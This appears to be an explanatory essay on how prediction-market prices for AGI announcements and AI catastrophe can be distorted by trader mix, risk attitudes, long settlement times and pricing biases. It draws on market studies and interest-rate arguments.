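The market's success was probably not luck, because six of the researchers' next seven election markets also forecast well. The exception was a market on the 1990 Senate race in Illinois, and they blamed its poor forecast on a lack of interest in trading it. In 1999 Forsythe and two co-authors acknowledged that they had no direct test of the hypothesis. The Kalshi election records, in which the busiest traders' bets did not follow their politics, are the closest thing to a direct test so far.

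### The price as a weighted average

Crane and Strumpf give a simple model of how much unbiased money a market needs. Each trader has a belief q, the probability they put on the event, and a weight λ, which measures how heavily they bet when the price differs from that belief. At a price p, a trader wants λ(q − p) Yes contracts, and a negative number means No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. That gives

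p = Σλq / Σλ

The price is the average belief, weighted by how heavily each person bets.

Suppose that believers put the chance of an AGI announcement at 70% and have a combined weight of 30, while skeptics put it at 15% and have a weight of 10. If nobody else trades, the price is

(30 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.15) / 40 = 0.56

Adding neutral traders who put the chance at 35% lowers the price. If their weight is 40, equal to both camps together, the price falls to 0.46. If their weight is 360, nine times that of the two camps, it falls to 0.37, which is still two cents above their estimate. A few marginal traders are therefore enough to correct the price only if they bet very heavily.

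If ten times as many believers and skeptics traded in the same proportions, the price would stay at 0.56. It would probably be steadier, and so might look more trustworthy, but it would be no more accurate.

### Two ingredients of a distortion

An unrepresentative group of traders does not necessarily distort the price. The selection gap is how much traders differ from a reference population on some trait. In Crane and Strumpf's model, the distortion is this gap multiplied by how much traders' beliefs depend on the trait, with both weighted by money.

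Suppose half of the people who follow AI are enthusiasts, who put the chance of AGI by some date at 60%, and the other half put it at 30%, so the average belief is 45%. If enthusiasts supply 75% of the money in the market, the selection gap is 25 percentage points and the difference in belief is 30 points.

0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075

The price would be 52.5 cents, 7.5 cents above the average belief. If the traders were instead unusually young, and young and old people agreed about AGI, the price would not be distorted.

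Kalshi's 2024 election markets had a large political selection gap, but it had no visible effect on the price. The money came from areas that voted 28% Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions.

AGI contracts are less likely to avoid distortion in this way. In an election market, the trait that attracts traders might be their age or party, and a Democrat can still expect a Republican to win. Committed believers in AGI trade *because* of what they expect, so the trait is almost the same as the belief, and the second number is bound to be large. Only a balance of money between the camps, or enough neutral money, can then keep the price undistorted.

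### When money is all that counts

The weighted average assumes that people bet more as the price moves further from their belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, instead studied risk-neutral traders, who care only about their expected profit and not about the risk of losing everything. Each trader spends a fixed budget entirely on whichever side looks cheap.

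Let the believers have B dollars in total and the skeptics S dollars. At a price of p for Yes, the believers buy B/p Yes contracts and the skeptics buy S/(1 − p) No contracts. The two numbers must be equal, so

B / p = S / (1 − p), which gives p = B / (B + S)

The price equals the believers' share of the money. If believers have $600 and skeptics $400, the believers buy 1,000 Yes contracts at 60 cents and the skeptics buy 1,000 No contracts at 40 cents. The price is 60 cents whether the believers put the chance at 70% or 95%, because they spend their whole budget either way. Their estimate affects the price only if it is below 60%. If they put the chance at 55%, for example, they would stop buying at 55 cents.

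News can have little effect on the price in such a market. Suppose an impressive new model raises the believers' estimate of the chance of AGI from 70% to 85% and the skeptics' from 15% to 30%. The price stays at 60 cents because neither group has more money to spend. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) derives a more general version of this result. When risk-neutral traders have limited budgets and start from different beliefs, the price reacts too little to information, and the effect is stronger when their initial beliefs are further apart.

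In Manski's model, a price of p is compatible with any average belief among traders between p² and 2p − p². Kalshi's April price of 44 cents for an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2029 could therefore have come from traders whose average belief, weighted by money, was between 19% and 69%. The range is narrower for prices near zero or one. Polymarket's price of 13 cents for an announcement by the end of 2026 implies a range of 2% to 24%.

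Manski showed that traders who learn from one another do not correct a bad price if they only move their beliefs toward that price. A trader who lowers their estimate of Yes from 95% to 70% after seeing a price of 60 cents still spends their whole budget on Yes.

### The reply

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, called Manski's model a worst case, because few people bet everything they have on a small advantage. They replaced risk neutrality with several common assumptions about how people avoid risk. Under one of these, logarithmic utility, a dollar matters less to someone the more dollars they already have. A trader with wealth y then buys

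y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

Under one set of assumptions, the price of a Yes contract exactly equals traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Under the other assumptions, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average when traders' beliefs spanned 10 points. When beliefs spanned 20 points, the gaps were larger but still small for ordinary levels of caution.

Beliefs about AGI can differ by much more than 20 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge in a footnote that their result may fail when beliefs are very spread out, especially if traders fall into two camps. The table applies their formulas to two such camps, where believers hold 60% of the money and skeptics, who put the chance at 15%, hold 40%.

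| Traders' attitude to risk | Price if believers say 70% | Price if believers say 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, as Manski assumes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic utility (price equals average belief) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| More cautious (risk aversion of 3, where logarithmic utility is 1) | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The cautious traders' prices are within two and five cents of the average belief, so the reply holds up fairly well even in this hard case. The risk-neutral price is 12 cents too high in the first column and three cents too low in the second.

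Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared the models with data. In a free contest called Probability Football, about 1,300 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning, and real-money market prices were generally close to their average estimate. The models fit the data best when traders were assumed to be quite cautious, with a risk aversion of about 5, and fit poorly under Manski's assumption.

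Manski's model may fit better where people bet small sums for fun. Someone who sets aside $50 for AGI contracts might put all of it on one side, because losing it would hardly matter. The $50 is then a fixed budget, as Manski assumes, and the person's total wealth has little effect on the price. No one has data on how AGI traders choose the size of their bets, so it is unclear which model describes them better.

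Even if the reply is right, it shows only that a price is close to the average belief of the people who trade. That average is unrepresentative if most of the money belongs to believers.

### Why correction may fail in a slow market

In principle, a one-sided group of traders should attract opponents, because skilled traders can profit by betting against people who overpay for Yes.

But in a multi-year contract a mistake has to be large before correcting it is worthwhile. Take a neutral trader who puts the chance of an announcement by the end of 2029 at 35% and wants to earn 10% a year on top of any interest. In early December 2026, with about 3.1 years to wait, this trader would buy Yes only below

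0.35 / 1.10^3.1 ≈ 26 cents

and would buy No, worth 65 cents, only below 48 cents, which means a Yes price above 52. Anywhere between 26 and 52 cents, the neutral trader stays out and believers and skeptics set the price by themselves. With six months left, the same trader would stay out only between 33 and 38 cents. A trader who expects to resell early may accept a smaller mistake.

The long wait also lets biased traders keep their money. In a market with frequent results, bad forecasters lose money to good ones, who gain influence over the price. Crane and Strumpf use this process to explain why experienced traders stop betting on their politics, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention it as a reason to trust an average weighted by wealth. A contract on 2029 may not settle until the end of that year. Until then, a believer who is wrong about AGI can lose money only by selling for less than they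 paid, and has as much influence as one who is right.

People who trade for entertainment can also distort the price. In a second, simpler model, Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that everyone agrees on the probability and bets only for excitement. The price is then correct unless more people favor one side for some other reason, such as loyalty to the Boston Red Sox. In that case, correcting the price takes either profit-seekers or people who don't care which side they are on. AGI contracts have few profit-seekers, but some hobbyists may not care which side they take, and they could correct a price just by picking the cheaper one.

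### Evidence from thinly traded markets

Crane and Strumpf found one group of contracts that drew little money and gave poor forecasts. On October 31, 2024, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the US House of Representatives. The contracts attracted $236,000 over six days, an average of less than $10,000 per race. The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

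In the 24 districts, Kalshi's prices scored 0.241 (lower is better), hardly better than always saying 50%, while FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192. The model did better in 20 of the districts, and betting on its forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked. In the Senate races, which drew about $10 million, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the model 0.094.

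These contracts ran for less than a week, so the cost of waiting cannot explain the mistakes. Small size alone may make a market inaccurate. But Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week. Polymarket, which listed 16 of the districts, did about as badly on them as Kalshi. The Brier score also treats prices that are too high and too low alike, so it doesn't show whether one-sided traders were responsible. The traders may instead have known little about the districts.

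Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets with wider spreads had smaller errors, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. Across 1,019 settled markets, each extra cent on their measure of the spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower, a large difference. If they are right that informed specialists explain this, a neglected AGI market might be more accurate than it looks.

Their evidence for the specialists is weak. The analysis doesn't show who traded in each market. Their example of a market with narrow spreads and many casual traders is a major election. But politics had one of the widest typical spreads of their eight categories, though most political markets are much smaller than a presidential race. When they looked directly for informed trading, they found that the first large trades in a market were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for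 all trades.

Differences between the questions might produce the same pattern. A well-judged 5% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, while a well-judged 50% chance has one of 0.25, even if equally skilled people trade both. Qin and Yang adjust for the average price in each market, but their adjustment is linear, so it cannot account for expected scores being low near 0% and 100% and high near 50%. If markets with wide spreads had more questions with probabilities near either extreme, they would appear more accurate even without specialists.

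In the same analysis, markets with higher VPIN had larger errors. VPIN is a measure that is high when most of the orders in a period are on the same side. Qin and Yang interpret high VPIN as a sign that some traders know more than others, but they note that in thinly traded markets it often means only that the orders all came from one direction. They could calculate it for only three of their eight categories: cryptocurrency, short-term price movements and politics. Their science and technology category, which includes AI, is not one of the three, so AI markets probably contributed little or nothing to either result.

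### How long can one large order hold a price?

How long the distortion lasts depends mainly on how many other people are watching the market, and it ranges from minutes to months. In one experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds was gone within roughly 20 minutes.

By contrast, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) found that one-sided trades can have a lasting effect on the price. In 817 Manifold markets, the researchers randomly either bought enough Yes to raise the price by five percentage points, bought enough No to lower it by five, or did nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other users reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but after 60 days prices were still higher in the Yes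 group, and lower in the No group, than they would otherwise have been.

Manifold's pricing system allows a one-sided group of traders to distort the price. Its users trade with an automated pool of Yes and No shares, and the price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. A trade must leave the product of the two numbers unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. A user who spends about 106 points on Yes leaves the pool with about 1,106 No shares and 904 Yes shares, which raises the price to 55%. The price stays there until someone else trades, which could take a month in a quiet market.

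The pool is only part of the explanation, since other users traded in many of the markets and still reversed only part of the change. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that some traders treat the price as information. When they see 55%, they conclude that another trader may know something they don't, and raise their own estimate. The researchers think that a five-point change was small enough to look plausible, and that a much larger one might have been less persuasive.

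Prices were harder to move in markets that had more traders, more activity or a price for the same question on another site. A follow-up experiment gave broadly similar results in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, so play money alone is not the reason the effects lasted.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of Camerer's bets faded faster partly because racing bettors see many similar races and probably agree roughly on what the odds should be. Traders in an AGI contract have nothing similar to compare it with and disagree widely, which should make a false price easier to sustain. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all publish prices on related questions, which gives AGI contracts some protection. This helps less if the same people set the prices on all three, or if traders on each site copy the others.

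Influencing the price in a large election market can be expensive when other traders resist. The Intrade bettor who kept Romney's price up on election day in 2012 had to keep spending, and the effect ended soon after the orders stopped. In autumn 2024, one trader with several accounts reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. Over the last month of the campaign, Trump's price there averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above those at Betfair and British bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap the trader caused. The economist Rajiv Sethi at first suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion after the trader's identity and motive became known.

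Distorting the price of Polymarket's AGI contract would take far less money. Suppose someone in June had wanted to keep the price of Yes at 20 cents when other traders thought it was worth 12. The buyer would first have had to take the existing offers below 20 cents, and all the visible orders on both sides of the market totaled only $9,139. After that, the buyer would have had to buy every Yes contract people wanted to sell at 20 cents. At the pace of the six days on record, which was 329 contracts, that would have been about 1,650 contracts a month, at a cost of roughly $330. If Yes was worth 12 cents, the expected loss on those contracts was about $130 a month.

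The higher price would probably have drawn in more sellers, so the actual cost might have been several times as much. A hobbyist could still have afforded it, and a trader who placed the same order out of sincere belief would have moved the price just as much without intending to manipulate it.

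## Are market prices for AGI by a given date too high or too low?

Cheap Yes contracts on AGI are probably somewhat overpriced, because two general biases both raise their prices. Above 50 cents, the biases push prices in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether those contracts are priced too high or too low. The evidence for both biases comes from markets on other subjects, mainly elections, sports and company news. The direct evidence from AI markets is two settled Polymarket contracts and a few comparisons between platforms, which is too little to answer the question.

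### Three predictions

If believers in AGI supply most of the money, prices should be too high, and across many separate AI questions, Yes would pay out less often than its price implied. If most of the money comes from skeptics, or from generalists who expect the world to change slowly, prices should be too low, and AI should keep reaching milestones that traders had thought unlikely. If the two sides supply about equal amounts, their biases should roughly cancel, and prices should be too high on some questions and too low on others.

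If the biases of believers and skeptics cancel out, that removes only the error that comes from an unbalanced group of traders. Both sides could still make the same mistake, such as misjudging how freely companies will use the term "AGI".

### Why distant prices drift toward 50 cents

One distortion has to come out before anyone can blame a price on believers or skeptics, because it would arise in any group of traders who dislike waiting. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive it from the cost of tying up money. Suppose a trader requires a 10% return by the time a contract settles. At a price of 80 cents, this trader buys Yes only if its chance is above

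0.80 × 1.10 = 88%

and buys No, which costs 20 cents, only if the chance of No is above 22%, meaning that Yes is below 78%. Traders whose estimates lie between 78% and 88% stay out. Most of that range is above the price, so the market loses more buyers of Yes than buyers of No, and the price falls.

At 10 cents the effect reverses. No costs 90 cents, and the trader needs a 99% chance of winning to buy it. Someone who thinks AGI has a 4% chance therefore considers Yes overpriced but doesn't buy No. As a result, a contract with a true probability of 10% tends to trade above 10 cents, and one with a true probability of 80% tends to trade below 80 cents. This looks the same as the favorite-longshot bias, but it can arise even if no trader misjudges a probability.

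Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade. Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained. The longest market in the data lasted 649 days, so applying the result to an AGI contract for 2030 means extrapolating.

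The bias was large enough to trade on. Page and Clemen applied a simple rule to the later half of their markets, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below, and it earned 9.55% on average. A trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it. That rate is high, but skilled traders who can reinvest their money every week may have one like it.

Page and Clemen's model fails at prices near zero and one. If a savings account pays 5%, nobody who cares only about money should pay more than 95 cents for a $1 contract that settles in a year, but people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders left at such prices may enjoy gambling or want to use the price to send a message.

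### How large is the pull?

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the same pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The paper estimates a slope b for each subject and length of time before settlement. Leaving aside a smaller correction for a general lean toward Yes or No, the slope turns a price p into a probability P:

P / (1 − P) = (p / (1 − p))^b

Prices are right if the slope b is 1 and too close to 50 cents if it is above 1. The average slope across the paper's groups of Kalshi trades was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 when more than a month remained. For trades with more than a month remaining, it was 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment.

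The study has no AI category, so the right slope for an AGI contract is uncertain. The table applies three of the study's slopes to Kalshi's spring 2026 prices.

| Kalshi contract | Price | Entertainment slope (0.96) | Average slope (1.32) | Politics slope (1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15¢ | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44¢ | 44% | 42% | 40% |
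| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 73¢ | 72% | 79% | 85% |

The correction hardly changes the 44-cent price, but it could cut the 15-cent price by two-thirds. It raises the price of the any-company contract, which is the highest, so a trader who expects the correction to apply should consider that contract underpriced. The study groups together all trades made more than a month before settlement, and most of them were probably much closer to settlement than we are to 2030. Le also estimates that about half of the variation between slopes is statistical noise.

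Other research suggests that waiting is only part of the cause. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines Kalshi contracts in their last ten days, when the cost of waiting is tiny. People who bought at 10 cents or less still lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought above 50 cents made a small profit. Takers, who accept posted offers, lost 31% on an average contract, and makers, who post the offers, lost 10%. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances reproduces the pattern. Traders in long-dated contracts may well overestimate small chances too, in addition to disliking the wait.

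On Polymarket, the measured bias depends on how researchers weight the trades. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when they pooled all the money, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when every contract counted equally. When they grouped related contracts into events and counted each event once, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents. Returns were worse in events with many contracts than in events with few. A set of AGI deadlines is one event with several contracts, so it could count once or many times. Results in the study's technology category also changed with the method.

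The same paper has some evidence against the waiting explanation. In certain events, Polymarket lets sellers use one deposit to cover several outcomes, which reduces the cash they tie up. If the cost of capital caused the bias, the bias should be smaller in those events, but it was not.

### What interest payments change

Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, which should weaken the pull of long-dated prices toward 50 cents. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the new policy by simulation because no market lasting more than about a year and a half had opened and settled under it.

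Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. The true chance of the event was either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know which, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They could also put their money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one expected to return 10%. The market settled after either four days or two years.

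Without interest, moving settlement from four days to two years raised the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, while a theoretical model adapted to the same setup had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders held in the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

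This is encouraging for AGI prices, but the simulated traders had an easier task than people trading on AGI do. Two hundred draws gave them good evidence, so they largely agreed about the right price, and a few willing traders were enough to move the market to it. No one has evidence of that quality about AGI. Maresca also left out cautious traders, because in trial runs they rarely bought any contracts. The simulation therefore shows that waiting need not distort a price much when traders are well informed and fairly bold, but not what happens when believers and skeptics disagree by 50 points.

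### Do traders simply like to buy Yes?

In every AGI contract on the exchanges, a "yes" bet is a bet that AGI will arrive. If people prefer to bet that things will happen, prices will be too high even when believers and skeptics are evenly matched.

Kalshi's records show a preference for Yes. In the 72.1 million trades summarized in jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, buyers of Yes at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while buyers of No at the same price gained 23%. If people merely overvalued long shots, both groups should have lost.

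*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) provides the closest match to an OpenAI contract. It separates Kalshi markets about one company or person from markets about broad measures such as inflation or share indexes. In 6,386 markets about one company or person, Yes traded on average 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which it paid out. The gap was widest in the middle of the price range, where contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time, 8.6 points less than their average price. In the broad markets, the gap was 0.2 points.

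Taken literally, this would lower Kalshi's 44-cent price for an OpenAI announcement by 2030 to about 35%. But many company markets are about short-term questions, such as which words executives will use on an earnings call, and traders who buy Yes on a word for fun may differ from those who buy Yes on AGI by 2030. The error also doesn't necessarily grow with time, so there is no good reason to multiply it by the number of years.

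At low prices, this preference for Yes and the pull toward 50 cents both raise the price, so a 15-cent contract is probably too expensive. At 73 cents, the preference for Yes still raises the price, but the cost of waiting lowers it.

It is less clear that *small* traders are responsible. On Kalshi's company markets, takers bought Yes in 61% of contracts, and takers tend to be the less successful traders on Polymarket. But Kalshi's public records don't show whether a taker is a hobbyist with $10 or a firm with $1 million. Larger trades are not necessarily more accurate, either. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true odds than prices in single-contract trades, though this result did not hold on Polymarket.

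Bartlett and O'Hara also explain why competition has not removed the error. A trader who only sold Yes would have made more in total than the makers did, but with much larger swings. Yes won in every market in the worst fifth of that trader's results, and the buyers in those markets were often informed. Makers reduce this risk by also buying Yes when someone offers it cheaply. A seller of Yes on AGI would face a greater risk, since one announcement could make the contracts for every later deadline pay out at once. As Kalshi grew from early 2025, takers in company markets lost increasingly often, so new traders seem to have added more optimism than they corrected. Makers' net profit still stayed between about one and three cents a contract, because their losing trades also became more expensive.

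An exchange could test whether traders prefer buying Yes regardless of the question by also listing the reverse question, "Will 2030 begin without any company having announced AGI?" If they do, the two Yes prices would tend to add up to more than a dollar, at least until someone traded on the difference.

### AGI contracts that have already settled

Polymarket ran a contract on whether OpenAI would announce that it had achieved AGI in 2024, and another for 2025. Both settled No. *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, a page compiled from public trading records, puts the 2024 contract's volume at $907,000. *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists $358,000 and 1,000 traders for the 2025 contract, though the trader count is suspiciously round and may be a display limit. The 2026 contract had reached only $78,000 by June.

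Neither page gives a price history, but the list of winners in 2024 allows a rough reconstruction. The most successful wallet made $47,000 on the No side after trading $114,000. Its purchases cannot have exceeded $114,000, so it earned at least

47 / 114 ≈ 41%

on what it paid. A No contract pays at most $1, so a return of 41% requires a price of 71 cents or less. At some point in 2024, then, Yes must have cost at least 29 cents. The same reasoning for the second wallet, which made $25,000 after trading $45,000, gives a Yes price of at least 36 cents. Another wallet roughly doubled $8,000 in less than a day, which suggests a brief jump to around 50 cents.

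Those prices look far too high in hindsight, but an event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time. Such misses would be good evidence of bias only if they kept recurring on independent questions, and the AGI contracts are not independent. If OpenAI had announced nothing by the end of 2025, it had also announced nothing by the end of 2024, so the two results amount to one observation.

Suppose that prices imply a 20% chance of an announcement each year, and a critic thinks the right figure is 10%. The chance of two years without an announcement is 0.8² = 64% if the market is right and 0.9² = 81% if the critic is right. After two such years, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should raise the critic's chance only slightly, from 50% to 56%.

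If Kalshi and Manifold had each listed the same two questions, someone who counted the six No results as independent observations would compare 0.8⁶ = 26% with 0.9⁶ = 53% and put the critic's chance of being right at 67%. The added confidence would come from counting the same two years three times. With one independent observation a year, it would take about 25 years without an announcement for the evidence to favor the critic by 20 to 1.

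A few committed believers may have lost real money on the 2024 contract. The five biggest losers all bet on Yes and together lost about $92,000, a third of it from one wallet that made only seven trades. People who are wrong lose their money sooner on a one-year contract than on a contract for 2030. This may be one reason that trading shrank in the later versions and that Yes was down to 13 cents in June 2026, though another is that less time was left by then.

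### Comparing forecasts made at the same time

A price can also be checked before 2030 against other forecasts of the same event made at about the same time. The best snapshot is a comparison The Information made in late 2025. Real-money exchanges priced the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during 2026 at 11% to 15%, while traders on Manifold gave even odds of AGI before 2036.

Even odds over ten years correspond to a constant chance of

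1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7% a year

so the exchanges appear to have been about twice as optimistic. The chance of AGI probably rises over the decade, which would make Manifold's implied figure for 2026 lower still and the difference larger.

But the two questions are different. OpenAI might announce AGI when most people would disagree, another company might build it first, or OpenAI might build it and say nothing. Suppose that Manifold's 6.7% is right for 2026, and that OpenAI would announce within the year in 60% of the cases where AGI arrived. That accounts for four points of a 13% price for an OpenAI announcement. The other nine require only about a 10% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI without having built what Manifold's traders had in mind. OpenAI might well have done so, since it later advertised an "AGI era". The two platforms' prices could therefore differ this much even if neither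 group of traders were biased.

Definitions matter just as much within one platform. In April 2025, a different Manifold market gave AGI a 61% chance of arriving before 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the even odds for 2036 a few months later, unless the questions defined AGI differently or opinion had shifted sharply. Metaculus's best-known AGI question uses another definition, which requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. A company could announce AGI years before any system could do both, so a later date on Metaculus would not show that Kalshi's traders were too optimistic.

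### Forecasters who expected too little

Past forecasts about AI capabilities, by contrast, suggest that the prices are too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a long tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects. By 2025 it could score their answers to four questions on AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. On one of the questions, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The skeptics who conceded public bets early had also underestimated AI progress.

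Specialists clearly did better than generalists on those four questions, though they too thought the results unlikely. If generalists supplied most of the money in AGI markets, that would be a reason to expect prices to be too low. But the four benchmark results, like AGI deadlines, all depend on the pace of AI progress, so one burst of faster progress could have made all four forecasts wrong. The forecasts also date from 2022. Traders in 2026 have seen the mistakes and may have corrected for them, or overcorrected.

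AI specialists are also not the same people as AI enthusiasts, whose record is mixed. Enthusiasts were right to expect rapid gains on tests of mathematics and knowledge. Elon Musk went further, forecasting that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and people who bought Yes on Polymarket in 2024 lost all the money they had spent on shares they held to the end. Predicting benchmark results correctly does not help much in predicting an announcement, because companies can pass one test after another without claiming AGI. Past underestimates of progress are therefore much stronger evidence that prices are too low for AI capabilities than for a contract that depends on OpenAI's wording.

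### What interest rates imply

If professional traders avoid AGI contracts, they may still reveal what they expect through the much larger market for long-term government bonds, as the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023. Mazlish later co-wrote the essay on savers, gamblers and sharps.

Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer or dead in ten years has little reason to save now. If investors believed that AGI was near, they would save less and borrow more, whether they expected it to bring wealth or extinction. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) would have to rise to attract lenders.

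A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich, and that without AGI incomes grow by 2% a year. Ignoring impatience, the ten-year real interest rate is then 2%. Now add a 30% chance that AGI makes everyone ten times richer within the decade. A dollar delivered in ten years is worth, compared with a dollar today,

0.30 × (1 / 10) + 0.70 × (1 / 1.02^10) ≈ 0.60

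which corresponds to a real rate of 5.2% a year. If AGI instead killed everyone, the dollar would be worth nothing in that case, and the rate would be 5.7%. The two kinds of AGI have opposite meanings for humanity but almost the same effect on interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI soon, because the US government was borrowing for 30 years at less than 2% above inflation at the time. A trader who disagreed could bet against bonds and profit without waiting for AGI, since bond prices fall as soon as other investors change their minds. If the real rate rises from 2% to 3%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its value. The bond market is also far too large for a few hobbyists to move.

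Critics reply that the bond market is too large for investors who expect AGI soon to move. These investors are a minority, and people with much more money trade against them. They also have better uses for their capital than betting on interest rates, such as buying shares in chipmakers and AI companies. Many professional investors may never have estimated when AGI will arrive. On this view, low rates reflect what most wealthy investors assume rather than what the best-informed ones know.

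Defenders of the argument answer that most people don't need to be informed, because those who know more have the most to gain and should keep trading until the price reflects what they know. Share prices once indicated that lithium was an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb while most of the public had no idea. But a trader who recognizes a secret ingredient can expect proof fairly soon and needs only a modest amount of money to move one small company's shares. A trader acting on a disputed forecast about the whole economy can't expect early proof and would need much more money to move prices. The objection therefore leaves low interest rates as only moderate evidence against early AGI. These rates suggest that the bond market resembles the skeptical or generalist group in the three predictions above.

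In a 2025 study, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in rates rather than their level. Long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the argument, yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that AGI was nearer. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall could mean that investors lowered their expectations of growth or that they came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or vast wealth, were less likely. With so few releases, unrelated economic news could also have affected the average change in yields.

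Bond yields respond to expectations about economic growth and human survival, whereas Kalshi's contract depends on a statement by OpenAI. The two markets could both be right if OpenAI announced AGI in 2029 and the economy kept growing at 2% a year.

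## What do prices on AI catastrophe mean when the winners could not collect?

Prices on AI extinction are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts, because nobody who bet on extinction could spend the winnings if it happened. Traders could still collect on a bet that OpenAI will announce AGI. Being unable to collect pushes the extinction price down, but other effects hold it up, so we can't tell from theory whether it is too low or too high. The evidence here comes from AI markets themselves, though they use Manifold's play money and many are tiny.

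### Why a believer has no financial reason to buy Yes

Suppose a contract on AI wiping out humanity within four years trades at 5 cents, and Maya puts the chance at 20%. On an ordinary question she would buy Yes, for an expected gain of

0.20 × $1 − $0.05 = 15 cents

But this dollar arrives only if Maya is dead. If she counts only money she could spend, the sum becomes

0.20 × $0 + 0.80 × $0 − $0.05 = −5 cents

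She would get the same answer if she put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. But a No share pays her $1 in every outcome she survives, so if she trades only for profit, No is the only side she could take.

Noah is sure that humanity will survive, and his trouble is that he would earn so little. No costs 95 cents and returns

(1 / 0.95)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 1.3% a year

A savings account paying 3.5% would turn 87 cents into a dollar over the same four years, so Noah should not pay more than 87 cents for No on an exchange that pays no interest. The price of Yes could therefore rise as high as 13 cents before he had any reason to bet against it.

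Maya's limit is the same if she would otherwise save the money, because extinction would make her savings worthless too. If fear makes her want to spend the money now, she will demand an even lower price for No. The 13-cent ceiling therefore depends mostly on interest rates and hardly at all on how likely extinction is. If the exchange paid 3.5% on open positions, as Kalshi does, the ceiling would fall nearly to zero, and profit-seekers could push the price of Yes that low however great the danger was.

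### Who is left on each side

Some people may still buy Yes to take a stand, to build a record of having warned early, or to resell. A reseller buys at 5 cents and sells at 10 after frightening news, taking the profit before any catastrophe happens. This ties the price to how worried other traders will be next month, which is related to the danger but doesn't measure it.

Resale can't support the price by itself. On the last day before the deadline, a buyer who cares only about money would pay nothing for Yes. A similar buyer one day earlier would know this and also pay nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to today. Resellers need a later buyer who wants Yes for some reason other than money.

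Whether the price is too high or too low then depends on how many people buy Yes to make a statement. Suppose the real chance of extinction is 10%. If few people do this, Yes might trade at 2 cents, which is too low. If many do, they could push it to 13 cents before profit-seekers responded, which is too high. If the real chance were 30%, the same crowd would still push the price only to 13 cents, which would be far too low.

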